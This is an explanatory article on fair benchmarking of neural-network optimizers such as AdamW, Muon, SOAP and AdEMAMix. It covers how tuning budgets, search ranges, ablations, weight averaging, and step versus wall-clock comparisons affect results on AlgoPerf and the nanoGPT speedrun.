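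A fully tuned Adam therefore can't lose to fully tuned momentum, because the search could always pick a huge $\epsilon$. If Adam loses, the search has missed Adam's best settings. The same argument applies to other pairs, since SGD is momentum with $\beta$ set to zero, and NAdam, which is Adam with Nesterov momentum, includes Nesterov's method as a special case.

The settings that make Adam behave like momentum might be too hard to find in practice. Choi and colleagues tested this on seven workloads, with tens to hundreds of trials per workload, and the more general optimizer never did worse than its special case. NAdam reached 77.1% accuracy with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the best published result with standard image preparation was 76.5%. Choi and colleagues could also contradict the rankings in earlier papers by changing the search spaces, and they concluded that the search space may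 be the most important factor behind those rankings.

For comparisons, Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with the list of settings the user is free to tune. By this definition, Adam with $\epsilon$ fixed at $10^{-8}$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ are two different optimizers, and a result for one doesn't apply to the other.

Results that depend on unlimited tuning don't help someone who can only do ten runs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad et al., 2020) argued that a fair comparison has to include the work of finding good settings. It found Adam the most practical choice, particularly when few tuning runs were allowed. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared fifteen optimizers in more than 50,000 training runs. Trying several optimizers with their default settings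 worked about as well as tuning a single one, and none of the newer methods consistently beat Adam. Both studies predate Muon and SOAP. More recent comparisons do find gains over AdamW, though smaller ones than the papers introducing the new optimizers claimed.

### Eleven optimizers, tuned one setting at a time

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent, which changes one setting at a time. The search starts from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper. It tries every value on a fixed list for one setting, keeps the best if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003, and moves to the next setting. It stops when a full pass through the settings brings no improvement.

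For AdamW, the search covered eight settings, including the batch size. With five values for each, a full grid would take 390,625 runs, while one pass of coordinate descent takes 32 beyond the starting run. An example for the 130-million-weight model began at a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1, and neither changed:

| Stage | Warmup steps | Batch size (sequences) | Gradient clipping limit | Validation loss |
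|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 256 | 1 | 3.298 |
| Round 1 | 2,000 | 256 | 1 | 3.282 |
| Round 2 | 2,000 | 128 | 1 | 3.263 |
| Final | 2,000 | 128 | 2 | 3.263 |

The total improvement is 0.035, slightly more than SF-NorMuon's lead of 0.032 over AdamW in the three-seed comparison. A longer warmup and a smaller batch can therefore lower the loss as much as a new optimizer does. The last change left the loss the same to three decimals, so it doesn't satisfy the stated rule for accepting a change.

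Coordinate descent can miss good combinations. For example, a low learning rate with a small batch might give a loss of 3.30. If raising only the learning rate gives 3.32 and enlarging only the batch gives 3.31, the search stops, even if doing both would give 3.27. The threshold of 0.003 is also small compared with some estimates of run-to-run noise. If each configuration runs once and $\sigma$ is 0.0043, a useless change passes the threshold 31% of the time. With the speedrun's $\sigma$ of 0.00145, it passes 7% of the time. Accepting a useless change does little harm to the settings, but it makes the recorded losses slightly too low.

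Repeating the full search for every model size and training length would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues ran it in six cases and then looked for settings that needed retuning as the scale changed. They counted a setting as stable if, in all six cases, at least one configuration with the same value of that setting came within 0.0064 of the best loss. In six more cases, they tuned only the settings that failed this test. These were learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only learning rate for Muon.

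For the largest model, they fitted a formula to the best values from all twelve cases,

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta$$

where $h$ is the best value of a setting, $N$ is the model size, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are fitted constants. To check the formula, they ran the full search once for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that the search found.

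They measured speedup in training data. For each model size, they fitted a curve of tuned AdamW's final loss against the amount of data, and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches some loss with 2 billion tokens and AdamW would need 2.8 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.4×. That was the largest speedup for any optimizer, although one passage of the paper gives the maximum as 1.5×. The gains were smaller for the largest models, as a later section discusses. Among the original papers' claims, SOAP's 1.4× came closest to the measured value. SOAP's paper was also one of the few that had tuned the baseline separately.

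The search also showed why giving every optimizer the same settings is unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for the matrix-based optimizer Kron and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each weight's update. Kron beat AdamW only with the higher weight decay. Lion probably needs a high weight decay because its learning rate is lower. It moves every weight by the full learning rate $\eta$ at each step, so it generally needs a lower $\eta$ than AdamW. Both optimizers shrink the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so if $\eta$ is six times lower, $\lambda$ has to be six times higher to shrink them equally.

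Tuning the baseline can fail for reasons outside the optimizer. Sophia's developers, who claimed a 2× speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, and with that data order AdamW worked best at a much lower rate than it does with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia had no significant speedup over AdamW for models under 500 million weights. Tuned settings are only good for the training program used to find them, so anyone who fixes the data loader has to tune again.

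Four of AdamW's settings also need retuning as the model grows. Apte and colleagues reused small-model settings for AdamW on the 772-million-weight model, so part of SF-NorMuon's lead there may come from those settings. Measuring how much would require a new search for AdamW's settings at that size.

#### Two careful studies that disagree

Semenov and colleagues (2025) also benchmarked optimizers for language models, and found that Mars and AdEMAMix, two extensions of AdamW, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of Mars, and they attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both Mars and AdEMAMix work by averaging out noise.

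This can't be the whole explanation, because Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Semenov and colleagues found Mars and AdEMAMix do particularly well with large batches, where their advantage ought to shrink. Differences in tuning may account for the rest. Semenov and colleagues' larger experiments, with 720 million weights and batches of a million tokens, used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002. These rates came from smaller models, and for some optimizers nobody had tuned them. Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million weights, and gave Muon separate rates for the matrices and the embeddings. Settling the question would require running both search procedures on the same model at both batch sizes.

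### Tuning for each workload or once for all

The current AlgoPerf results include a tuning experiment separate from the leaderboard. Kasimbeg and colleagues used a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling, to choose 100 settings for each of four optimizers. They ran every setting on all nine workloads. The optimizers were Muon, AdEMAMix, NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum) and a single-machine version of DiLoCo. This version of DiLoCo runs AdamW for 50 to 150 steps at a time, then applies momentum to the total change in the weights.

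A setting's score on a workload is the time budget divided by the time it needs to reach the target, so 1 means exactly on budget and 2 means in half the time. If a run misses the target, a fitted curve predicts when it would have got there, and the score is zero if that is later than twice the budget. Some of the scores therefore rest on predicted times. Let $S_w(c)$ be the score of setting $c$ on workload $w$. The two ways of tuning then differ only in the order of averaging and choosing the best:

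$$\text{per workload} = \frac19\sum_{w}\max_c S_w(c), \qquad \text{one setting for all} = \max_c \frac19\sum_{w}S_w(c)$$

An optimizer might have one setting that scores 2.0 on images and 0 on text, another that scores 0 on images and 2.0 on text, and a third that scores 1.1 on both. Tuning separately for each workload would give 2.0 on both, but the best single setting would give only 1.1.

| Optimizer | Tuned per workload | One setting for all | Share retained | Settings with an average score of 0.2 or less |
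|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

Muon ranks first when each optimizer is tuned separately for each workload, but NAdamW ranks first when each must use one setting for all nine. The first ranking is relevant to a team that will train the same kind of model many times and has the resources to tune beforehand. The second better reflects the situation of someone with a new task and no time to tune, although Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the shared setting using the same nine workloads, so it may do worse on a new one.

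NAdamW's lead with one setting for all workloads is also fragile. The difference of 0.062 in the average is equivalent to a difference of 0.56 on just one of the nine workloads. If Muon's common setting had reached one more target, even at 1.75 times the budget, Muon would have come first in both columns. Muon's lead with tuning per workload is much larger, but those scores depend more on luck, because the experimenters picked the best of 100 runs on each workload and didn't rerun the winners.

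DiLoCo's failure rate of 1% is weak evidence that it is easy to tune, because its search range was much narrower than the other optimizers'. Its learning rate varied by a factor of 3.3, from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NAdamW's varied by a factor of 500, Muon's by 1,000 and AdEMAMix's by 10,000. If good learning rates covered a factor of about three, almost every DiLoCo draw would hit them, but only about one NAdamW draw in five would. DiLoCo's narrow range was presumably chosen using earlier experiments that the comparison doesn't count.

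AdEMAMix's tuning range causes a different problem. The optimizer adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, with a weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary AdamW, but the sweep only covered values from 1 to 10. Without $\alpha=0$ in the sweep, a well-tuned AdEMAMix is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as AdamW.

Two Muon entries on the self-tuning leaderboard show how much a single choice of settings can matter. They came sixth and tenth of 13, with different settings and software. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran the sixth-placed entry's code with the tenth-placed entry's settings, which raised the score from the tenth-placed entry's 0.285 to 0.314. Switching to the sixth-placed entry's settings as well raised it to 0.423, so the change of settings added almost four times as much to the score as the change of code.

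### The moving baseline of the nanoGPT track

On the speedrun's optimizer track, *Leaderboard* lists three baselines from 26 April 2026:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 5,625 |
| Muon | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3,600 |
| Muon | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 3,500 |

Raising Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a quarter had already saved 100 steps, and by June the Muon baseline needed only 3,250. Part of that improvement apparently came from settings that entrants had found for NorMuon, such as a learning rate of 0.035. An optimizer that needed 3,300 steps would have beaten the April baseline by 200 steps but lost to the June one by 50. At the rate assumed earlier, the 250 steps between the two baselines correspond to a loss difference of about 0.017, more than ten times the track's run-to-run noise, so the 200-step lead over the April baseline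 would have looked secure.

The revisions also changed Muon's lead over AdamW. In April, Muon was 1.61 times as fast, measured in steps. If AdamW stays at 5,625 steps, the June figure is 1.73, but the increase comes from more work on Muon's settings. Both figures are well above the 1.4× ceiling that Wen and colleagues measured with a tuned AdamW. Their example for a model of similar size ended with a batch of 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same batch size as the track's. Its AdamW learning rate was 0.008, five times the track's, and its warmup was 2,000 steps instead of 250. This doesn't prove that the track's AdamW is under-tuned, because the two networks have different shapes and the best rate may differ between them. But sweeping its learning rate upwards from 0.0015 would test this with little compute.

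New optimizers can suffer from poor tuning as well. Prime Intellect found that when its coding agents tried a new optimizer, they often adjusted its special settings without first retuning the learning rate. The agents dropped Shampoo and SOAP in the first round, perhaps for this reason, but in the last round both agents' best entries used SOAP for some weight matrices.

Shampoo's result on the track later improved because of a numerical flag that its documentation didn't mention. Shampoo is unusually sensitive to numerical details. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, it keeps running sums $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and computes the update

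$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

The negative powers magnify the directions in which $L$ and $R$ are smallest, which are also the ones rounding errors affect most. If the true value in some direction is $10^{-8}$, the power $-1/4$ turns it into a factor of 100. If rounding reduces the value to $10^{-12}$, the factor becomes 1,000, and the step in that direction is ten times too large. Shampoo implementations therefore have options that control the precision of the calculation or set a lower limit on these values.

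#### What counts as tuning

The Shampoo case led to a dispute over whether changing such a flag counts as tuning. One argument is that it doesn't, because the flag only makes the program compute the intended update more accurately. On this view, the earlier, worse score was due to a faulty implementation, and correcting it gives Shampoo no unfair advantage. The opposing argument is that someone had to look for the flag and try it, and that nobody searched the other optimizers' code as thoroughly. A user who followed the documentation would also have got the worse result.

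Adam's $\epsilon$ shows why it is hard to separate numerical options from hyperparameters. Adam's inventors introduced $\epsilon$ only to avoid division by zero, and TensorFlow's documentation called it a constant for numerical stability. Yet some successful image models used values up to eight orders of magnitude away from the default, and Choi and colleagues found that tuning it could decide whether Adam beat momentum. An option that changes the final loss has to count as a hyperparameter, whatever its purpose. By Choi and colleagues' definition, Shampoo with the default flag and with the changed flag are two entries, so a fair table lists both.

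Schedule length also needs fair tuning. Prime Intellect's best entry used a learning-rate schedule of 3,050 steps, but the model reached the target loss at about step 2,920, before the learning rate had finished decaying. The track allows this, and any optimizer can use such a schedule. If only the new entry does, some of its lead comes from the schedule, so the investigator has to tune the baseline's schedule length too.

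### A procedure for equal tuning

The experimenter must first define an equal budget. Giving each optimizer the same number of trials is simple, and fair if the optimizers take about equally long per step. Otherwise, equal compute is better. One Muon entry to AlgoPerf took almost twice as long per step as the NAdamW baseline on the click-prediction workload, so 100 NAdamW trials take about as much compute time as 51 Muon trials with the same number of steps. The budget should include the preliminary runs used to decide where to search. Earlier experience is harder to count. Choi and colleagues admit that their first guesses relied on what they already knew about particular models and optimizers.

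Each optimizer should have its own search ranges, even for settings that share a name. For example, a weight-decay range of 0.01 to 0.2 contains AdamW's best value but excludes Lion's. For most settings, the experimenter should space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.001 to 0.01 gets as many trials as 0.01 to 0.1. For momentum, the experimenter should space $1-\beta$ this way, since evenly spaced values of $\beta$ would rarely come close to 0.999. Values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for $1-\beta$ correspond to averaging over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 gradients. If two settings depend on each other, the search can vary a combination of them. Choi and colleagues tuned Adam's $\epsilon$ together with the ratio of the learning rate to $\epsilon$, because a larger $\epsilon$ needs a larger learning rate.

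Every trial should run to the end of its schedule. Wen and colleagues found that a change in weight decay can speed up early progress and then leave the run stuck at a higher loss. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, so they may have rejected good settings.

#### When the best value lies at the edge

If the best value is the highest or lowest one tried, the search has probably not gone far enough. Suppose AdamW's losses at learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 are 3.40, 3.36 and 3.33. The experimenter should then try 0.004 and 0.008. If the losses there are 3.31 and 3.32, the search can stop, because the learning rates on either side of 0.004 give higher losses. Stopping at 0.002 would have overstated the new optimizer's lead over AdamW by 0.02.

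In a random search over many settings, a trial will often have at least one setting near the edge of its range by chance. If each of seven settings has a 10% chance of lying in the outermost 5% at either end of its range, this happens in 52% of trials. A check for ranges that are too narrow should therefore compare the best trials with all trials. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data, and found that tuning often changed the ranking. To check its ranges, the paper counted how often a trial had at least one setting within 5% of an edge, both among the best 10% of trials and among all trials. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges don't seem to have limited the best trials. If the best trials had been near an edge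 much more often, better settings would probably have been outside the ranges.

The investigator can combine the two checks. The count over many trials shows whether the ranges as a whole are too narrow, and a plot of loss against each setting shows which range to extend. If extending a range for one optimizer takes ten more trials, the other optimizer should also get ten more.

#### Score against budget

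Comparing optimizers at a single tuning budget can favour either one, so the experimenter should plot the expected best score against the number of trials, using the method from the previous section. In the AlgoPerf sweep, DiLoCo had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five trials, because almost any of its settings worked. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. DiLoCo would therefore have won a comparison at three trials and lost one at 50, and both results would have been correct for their budgets, given the search ranges that the experimenters had chosen.

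The baseline's curve also shows whether its tuning is finished. If doubling the number of trials still lowers the expected loss by 0.01, then a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that the new optimizer is better. A reasonable rule is to keep tuning the baseline until another doubling would lower the expected loss by less than the smallest lead worth reporting. A flat curve doesn't prove that the search ranges were wide enough, so the check at their edges is still needed. It also helps to compare the result with the best published baseline for the same workload, since someone else may have found better settings in a region that the search left out.

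### Should an optimizer pay for its extra settings?

Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that optimizers with more settings do worse when the tuning budget is limited, and that this is unavoidable in practice. The arithmetic of random search supports them. If a third of each setting's range is good and the settings don't interact, a random draw has a 1 in 27 chance of getting three settings right, and 80 trials give a 95% chance of at least one success. With seven settings, the chance per draw falls to 1 in 2,187, and reaching the same 95% takes about 6,550 trials. A practitioner has to run those extra trials, so a comparison that gives every optimizer unlimited tuning hides a real disadvantage.

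The number of settings is a poor measure of how much tuning an optimizer needs, because some settings have a default that works everywhere and others need a new value for every task. Muon had more settings than NAdamW in the AlgoPerf sweep, but Wen and colleagues had to retune only Muon's learning rate when they increased the model size, compared with four settings for AdamW. The count is also uncertain, since Kasimbeg and colleagues list three settings for NAdamW in one table and seven in another, and five and nine for Muon.

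It is fairer to give each optimizer the same number of tuning trials and let whoever enters it decide which settings to search and which to fix. They can then enter an optimizer with nine settings by fixing eight at their defaults and tuning only one. If the defaults are good, the extra settings do no harm. They may also enter a version with all nine free, which would probably do worse with ten trials and might do better with 1,000. The defaults have to come from other workloads. Otherwise, whoever chose them has already done part of the tuning on the test workloads, as may have happened with DiLoCo's narrow search ranges.

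The more often someone will use the tuned settings, the less the compute spent on tuning should count. In the AlgoPerf sweep, NAdamW with one setting for all workloads needed very roughly the whole time budget, and Muon with tuning per workload needed about half. A search of 100 full-length trials uses 100 time budgets and then saves about half a budget per run, so it takes about 200 further runs of the same workload to make up for the search. A company that retrains an advertising model every day would reach that point within a year. Someone who trains one large model never would, and has to tune on smaller models and extrapolate the settings, as Wen and colleagues did for a model with 1.2 billion weights.

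## Finding which change produced the gain

A lead can hold up under fresh seeds and fair tuning and still have little to do with the optimizer. A new optimizer comes as part of a training program that often differs from the baseline's in other ways. In the speedrun's main contest, the record fell from the equivalent of 45 minutes to about 3 minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists at least twelve changes behind that drop, including Muon, new attention patterns, 8-bit arithmetic and a different learning-rate schedule, so the two times alone aren't enough to work out Muon's share.

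The same few changes tend to accompany a new optimizer:

| Accompanying change | How it can improve the result without a better update rule |
|---|---|
| Weight averaging | It smooths out the random movement of the weights |
| Learning-rate schedule | A run that ends with a small step size usually has a lower final loss |
| Initialization | Better starting weights save early steps |
| Gradient clipping | Fewer bad batches disrupt the run, so a higher learning rate may work |
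| Batch size | A larger batch makes each step more accurate but uses more data |
| Numerical precision | Lower precision saves time, and higher precision can make the update more accurate |
| Framework | Two software libraries run the same network at different speeds |
| Faster code | The same update takes less time |

Some changes are easy to overlook. In AlgoPerf's tuning sweeps, for example, AdEMAMix ran with a gradient clipping limit of 0.5, while NAdamW's limit was 1.0.

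### Checking that the mechanism was active

The cheapest test is to log how much the new mechanism contributes during training, because it needs no extra runs. AlgoPerf's second-placed entry shows why this matters. It was nominally AdEMAMix. To add the slow average of gradients, $s_t$, Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, replace $\hat m_t$ in AdamW's update with

$$\hat m_t+\alpha_t\,s_t, \qquad s_t=\beta_3\,s_{t-1}+(1-\beta_3)\,g_t$$

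With their usual $\beta_3$ of 0.9999, half of the weight in $s_t$ falls on the last 6,930 or so gradients. In AdamW's own average, with a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, half falls on the last six. Some runs diverged early when the slow average was at full strength from the start, so Pagliardini and colleagues phase it in over a warmup of $T$ steps:

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\,\min(t/T,\,1)$$

$\beta_3$ rises from 0.9 to its final value over $T$ warmup steps. $T$ is typically the length of the run, but the AlgoPerf entry used 500,000 steps for every workload. AlgoPerf's suggested run lengths are about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the warmup would be between 1.6% and 22.6% complete at the end of a run.

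Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that this entry, which scored 0.5191, was effectively well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry set the warmup to 60% of each workload's suggested length, so the slow average did reach full strength. It scored 0.2464 and came twelfth. The table covers the six workloads where at least one of the two entries reached the target. Its fourth column assumes a final $\alpha$ of 5, within the range of 4 to 10 that Pagliardini and colleagues recommend.

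| Workload | Steps, 500,000-step warmup | Warmup completed | $\alpha_t$ at the target | Steps, 60% warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 8,371 | 1.7% | 0.08 | missed |
| MRI | 10,206 | 2.0% | 0.10 | 7,507 |
| Molecules | 27,247 | 5.4% | 0.27 | 21,236 |
| Language modelling | 44,503 | 8.9% | 0.45 | 30,636 |
| Speech (Conformer) | 67,706 | 13.5% | 0.68 | missed |
| Translation | 112,742 | 22.5% | 1.13 | missed |

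On click prediction, the entry was almost AdamW. If $\beta_3$ were still close to $\beta_1$, the two averages would be nearly equal and their sum would be about $1.08\,\hat m_t$, which would only raise the learning rate by 8%. The translation run was less like AdamW. With a final $\beta_3$ of 0.9999, half of the slow average's weight would by then fall on roughly the last 1,560 gradients, and its coefficient would be larger than the fast one's. So Kasimbeg and colleagues' phrase "near zero" is too strong for the longest runs. Rerunning the entry with $\alpha$ fixed at 0 and everything else unchanged would show how much the slow average contributed.

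The twelfth place is weak evidence against AdEMAMix. It ranked low because it reached only three targets. On those three, it needed 22% to 31% fewer steps than the entry with the long warmup, although the two also differed in other settings. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose to second place and the entry with the long warmup fell to seventh. Other experiments suggest that the slow average can help. Pagliardini and colleagues used AdEMAMix to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights on 101 billion tokens, and it matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. Semenov and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that raising $\beta_3$ is crucial in long runs.

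Logging can also rule out an explanation when a mechanism works as intended. Muon is supposed to make the stretching factors of each update equal, so the largest divided by the average should be close to 1. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (Frans, Abbeel and Levine, 2025) measured this ratio during training and found it was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for SOAP and about 12 for Adam. Yet SOAP reached a lower loss than Muon, and using extra computation to make Muon's update more exact didn't close the gap. More accurate equalization therefore can't explain SOAP's lead.

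### Changing one thing at a time

When two programs differ in several ways, the experimenter can make the changes one by one and measure the score after each. Kasimbeg and colleagues did this for the two Muon entries on AlgoPerf's leaderboard. The difference in code, which the previous section's comparison treated as a single change, combined a change of framework with a faster way of computing the update.

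| Framework | Computation of the update | Settings | Score | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Repeated on every GPU | JAX entry's | 0.2845 | |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | JAX entry's | 0.2969 | +0.012 |
| PyTorch | Shared among GPUs | JAX entry's | 0.3137 | +0.017 |
| PyTorch | Shared among GPUs | PyTorch entry's | 0.4231 | +0.109 |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | PyTorch entry's | 0.3827 | −0.040 |

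The second row isolates the framework, JAX or PyTorch, which affects how fast each workload runs. The third isolates sharding. In the simple version of Muon, all four GPUs orthogonalize every weight matrix, so they all do the same work. With sharding, each GPU does about a quarter of the work and sends its results to the others, which saves time and leaves the update mathematically the same. The fourth row isolates the hyperparameters. The final row removes sharding again to show how much it helps with the better hyperparameters.

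The steps don't fully separate the changes, because the submitted PyTorch version orthogonalizes in 16-bit arithmetic and the JAX version in 32-bit, so either the framework step or the sharding step also includes a change of precision. The smallest gains could also be due to chance. One workload can contribute up to a ninth of the score, or 0.111, so narrowly hitting or missing its target can outweigh a gain of 0.012.

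Sharding adds 0.017 with the JAX entry's settings but 0.040 with the PyTorch entry's settings. Faster steps help only if the run can reach the target at all, and the better settings made that possible on more of the workloads where sharding saves time. For any two changes A and B, the size of this dependence is

$$I=f(AB)-f(A)-f(B)+f(0)$$

where $f$ is the score with the changes in brackets. Here $I$ is 0.024. If the experimenter adds sharding first, it accounts for 13% of the total PyTorch gain of 0.126. If the experimenter adds it last, it accounts for 32%. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports only one order has to say which. Averaging the two orders gives 0.029 for sharding and 0.098 for the settings, but that is a convention for dividing up a joint effect.

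Three changes make eight possible combinations, and Kasimbeg and colleagues ran five. They did not run JAX with the PyTorch entry's settings, so the framework's effect of 0.012 may be different with those settings.

### Removing components from a finished optimizer

Removing one component at a time from the finished program takes only one configuration per component. Prime Intellect had its coding agents do this on the speedrun's optimizer track in May 2026. The agents' best entries combined many modifications of Muon with new schedules and initial weights. The agents tended to keep adding components, and only about 5% of their roughly 10,000 runs were spent on removing them.

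In the most thorough round, removing components improved the record by about 20 steps, so some of them had been making the optimizer worse. The agent also retuned some hyperparameters in that round, which may account for part of the gain. Because the gain is only about as large as the run-to-run noise, each removal has to be tested with many seeds to tell whether that component helps.

Removing one component at a time can also mislead when two components do the same job. Suppose a baseline needs 3,250 steps, adding A or B alone reduces that to 3,150, and adding both reduces it to 3,140. Removing either one from the full version adds only 10 steps, so both look nearly useless, but removing both adds 110. Adding each component to the baseline by itself reveals the overlap, but this test misses components that work only in combination. An investigator with the resources should run both tests.

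Prime Intellect's entries probably contain some overlap of this kind. Its 2,950-step entry used two modifications, Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, that were switched off in its 2,930-step entry. The entries also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the two modifications are useless, but it makes them good candidates for removal.

The software that runs the agents could also get undeserved credit for a record. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the software's effect by running the same three AI models on the speedrun with different agent software. One model ran about six times as many side experiments per training run with the new software as with the alternative, but the choice of software had little effect on the final records compared with the noise.

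### Giving the baseline the same additions

Weight averaging deserves particular attention because it can improve almost any optimizer. The experimenter keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\bar\theta_t=\gamma\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_t$$

and scores $\bar\theta_t$ instead of the latest weights. Training itself doesn't change. If only the new optimizer gets this treatment, part of its lead belongs to the averaging.

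Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, measured the effect on 17 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, such as house prices and insurance records. They compared 15 optimizers, generally tuned each with 100 trials per dataset, and retrained the chosen configuration with ten seeds. For a plain neural network, the average improvements over AdamW, in percent, were:

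| | Latest weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0 | 0.66 |
| Muon | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Muon with averaged weights leads ordinary AdamW by 0.42. When both optimizers use averaging, AdamW leads by 0.24. These mean leads may depend on a few datasets, though, since AdamW with averaging and Muon without it each beat ordinary AdamW significantly on 12 of the 17.

The same problem appears within a single dataset when predicting California house prices. The typical error was 0.4936 with AdamW and 0.4708 with Muon and weight averaging, a difference of 0.0228. Averaging AdamW's weights too lowered its error to 0.4752, which removed about four-fifths of the apparent lead. The remaining 0.0044 is significant over ten seeds.

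Averaging doesn't explain all of Muon's results. On four stronger types of network, Muon without averaging beat ordinary AdamW in 43 of 68 comparisons and lost three. AdamW with averaging beat it in 23 and lost 14. The experiments also used no separate learning-rate schedule, and averaging probably helps more when the step size stays large until the end of training. A baseline with averaged weights needs its own tuned $\gamma$ and, in some image models, batch normalization statistics collected at the averaged weights.

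If an addition is hard to give to both optimizers, the experimenter can sometimes remove it from both. Pagliardini and colleagues suspected that the usual learning-rate decay might affect their comparison, so they trained AdamW and AdEMAMix with a constant rate after warmup. AdEMAMix's lead grew and then held steady, and it remained when they lowered the rate at the end. The decay schedule therefore hadn't created the lead.

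#### Moving the new mechanism into other optimizers

A mechanism that really helps should often help in more than one optimizer. Frans and colleagues tested this with variance adaptation, the division by a typical gradient size that Adam performs for each weight. They trained a language model with 162 million weights and used the same initial weights and data order every time. They tuned four settings for each optimizer and left out extras such as weight averaging where possible. A separate Adam with fixed settings handled the embeddings and other special weights. This gave three pairs of optimizers that differ mainly in whether they use variance adaptation:

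| Without variance adaptation | Loss | With variance adaptation | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | 3.006 | Adam | 2.982 | 0.024 |
| SPlus | 2.954 | SOAP | 2.939 | 0.015 |
| Muon | 2.964 | AdaMuon | 2.950 | 0.014 |

The gains are similar in size to Muon's lead of 0.018 over Adam. The published margins of 0.003 to 0.008 are for changes in loss between neighbouring hyperparameter values, not between seeds, so no single pair is conclusive. The agreement between three quite different optimizers is better evidence, although a change with no real effect would still lower the loss in all three pairs by chance one time in eight.

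*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) did something similar on the speedrun's optimizer track with Hyperball, which keeps the size of each weight matrix constant instead of using weight decay. Adam with Hyperball finished in 4,875 steps, compared with 5,625 for the track's AdamW baseline. But that baseline may be poorly tuned, so we can't attribute the whole 750-step gain to Hyperball. With NorMuon, which had a stronger baseline, Hyperball lowered the average loss at 3,250 steps only from 3.2789 to 3.2778.

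When differences are this small, it is important to run both versions on the same hardware and software. Hu and colleagues changed only Muon's rule for weighting old gradients. They reran the official baseline on the same GPU as their own version, with eight seeds for each. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* compared eight new runs with ten public runs of the Muon baseline. The new optimizer saved 50 of 3,250 steps, but a difference in hardware or software versions is harder to rule out as part of the cause.

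### Comparing steps with seconds

Measuring a lead in both steps and seconds makes its cause easier to find. If the lead appears only in seconds, it may come from the framework, the precision or the implementation. If it appears only in steps, and both optimizers used the same batch size, the update may be better but take too long to compute.

Frans and colleagues' measurements show how the ranking of optimizers can change when they are compared by total time instead of steps. An optimizer's total time, as a fraction of Adam's, is the fraction of Adam's steps it needs multiplied by its time per step relative to Adam's.

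| Optimizer | Steps (Adam = 1) | Time per step (Adam = 1) | Total time (Adam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, matrices updated every 10 steps | 0.66–0.68 | 3.1 | 2.0–2.1 |
| SOAP, matrices updated every 100 steps | 0.71–0.74 | 1.2 | 0.85–0.89 |
| AdaMuon | 0.74–0.77 | 1.07 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Muon | 0.80–0.83 | 1.07 | 0.86–0.89 |

The version of SOAP that needs the fewest steps takes twice as long as Adam. Better code could shorten that time, so the measured time applies only to this implementation and hardware.

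On AlgoPerf, the corrected Schedule-Free AdamW came first in PyTorch and fifth in JAX, with the same main hyperparameters. A step on ResNet-50 took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX, but a step on one of the speech models took 5.5 times as long in JAX as in PyTorch. When Kasimbeg and colleagues also ranked the entries by steps, the PyTorch version still came first and the JAX version came sixth. That ranking doesn't fully remove the effect of speed, because a run that exceeds its time limit gets no step count even if a few more steps would have brought it to the target.

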